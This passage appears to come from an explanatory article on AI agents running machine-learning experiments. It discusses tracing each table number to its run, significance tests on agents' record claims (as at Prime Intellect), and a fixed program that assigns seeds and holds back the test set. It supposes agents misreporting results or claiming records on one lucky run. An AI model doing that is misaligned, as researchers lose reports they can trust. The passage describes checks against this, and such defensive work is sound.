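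Ablation tables contain many similar numbers, so a score from the wrong seed looks plausible. A paper written by an agent therefore needs to link each number in a table to the run that produced it, as well as publish every run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest inserting values directly from result files instead of retyping them.

Some teams already put statistical rules in their agents' instructions. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents search for faster ways to train a language model and required each new record to pass a significance test. This stops an agent from claiming a record on one lucky run, but the threshold also has to get stricter as the number of attempts grows.

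It is safer to have a fixed program, rather than the agent, carry out the later steps. The program can assign the seeds, record every run and use the held-out test once, after the agent has named its final candidates. The agent can still do the screening, where a false lead does little harm. It can also do the retuning, which may be where agents help most, because tuning someone else's baseline is slow, dull work that human researchers have often skipped.
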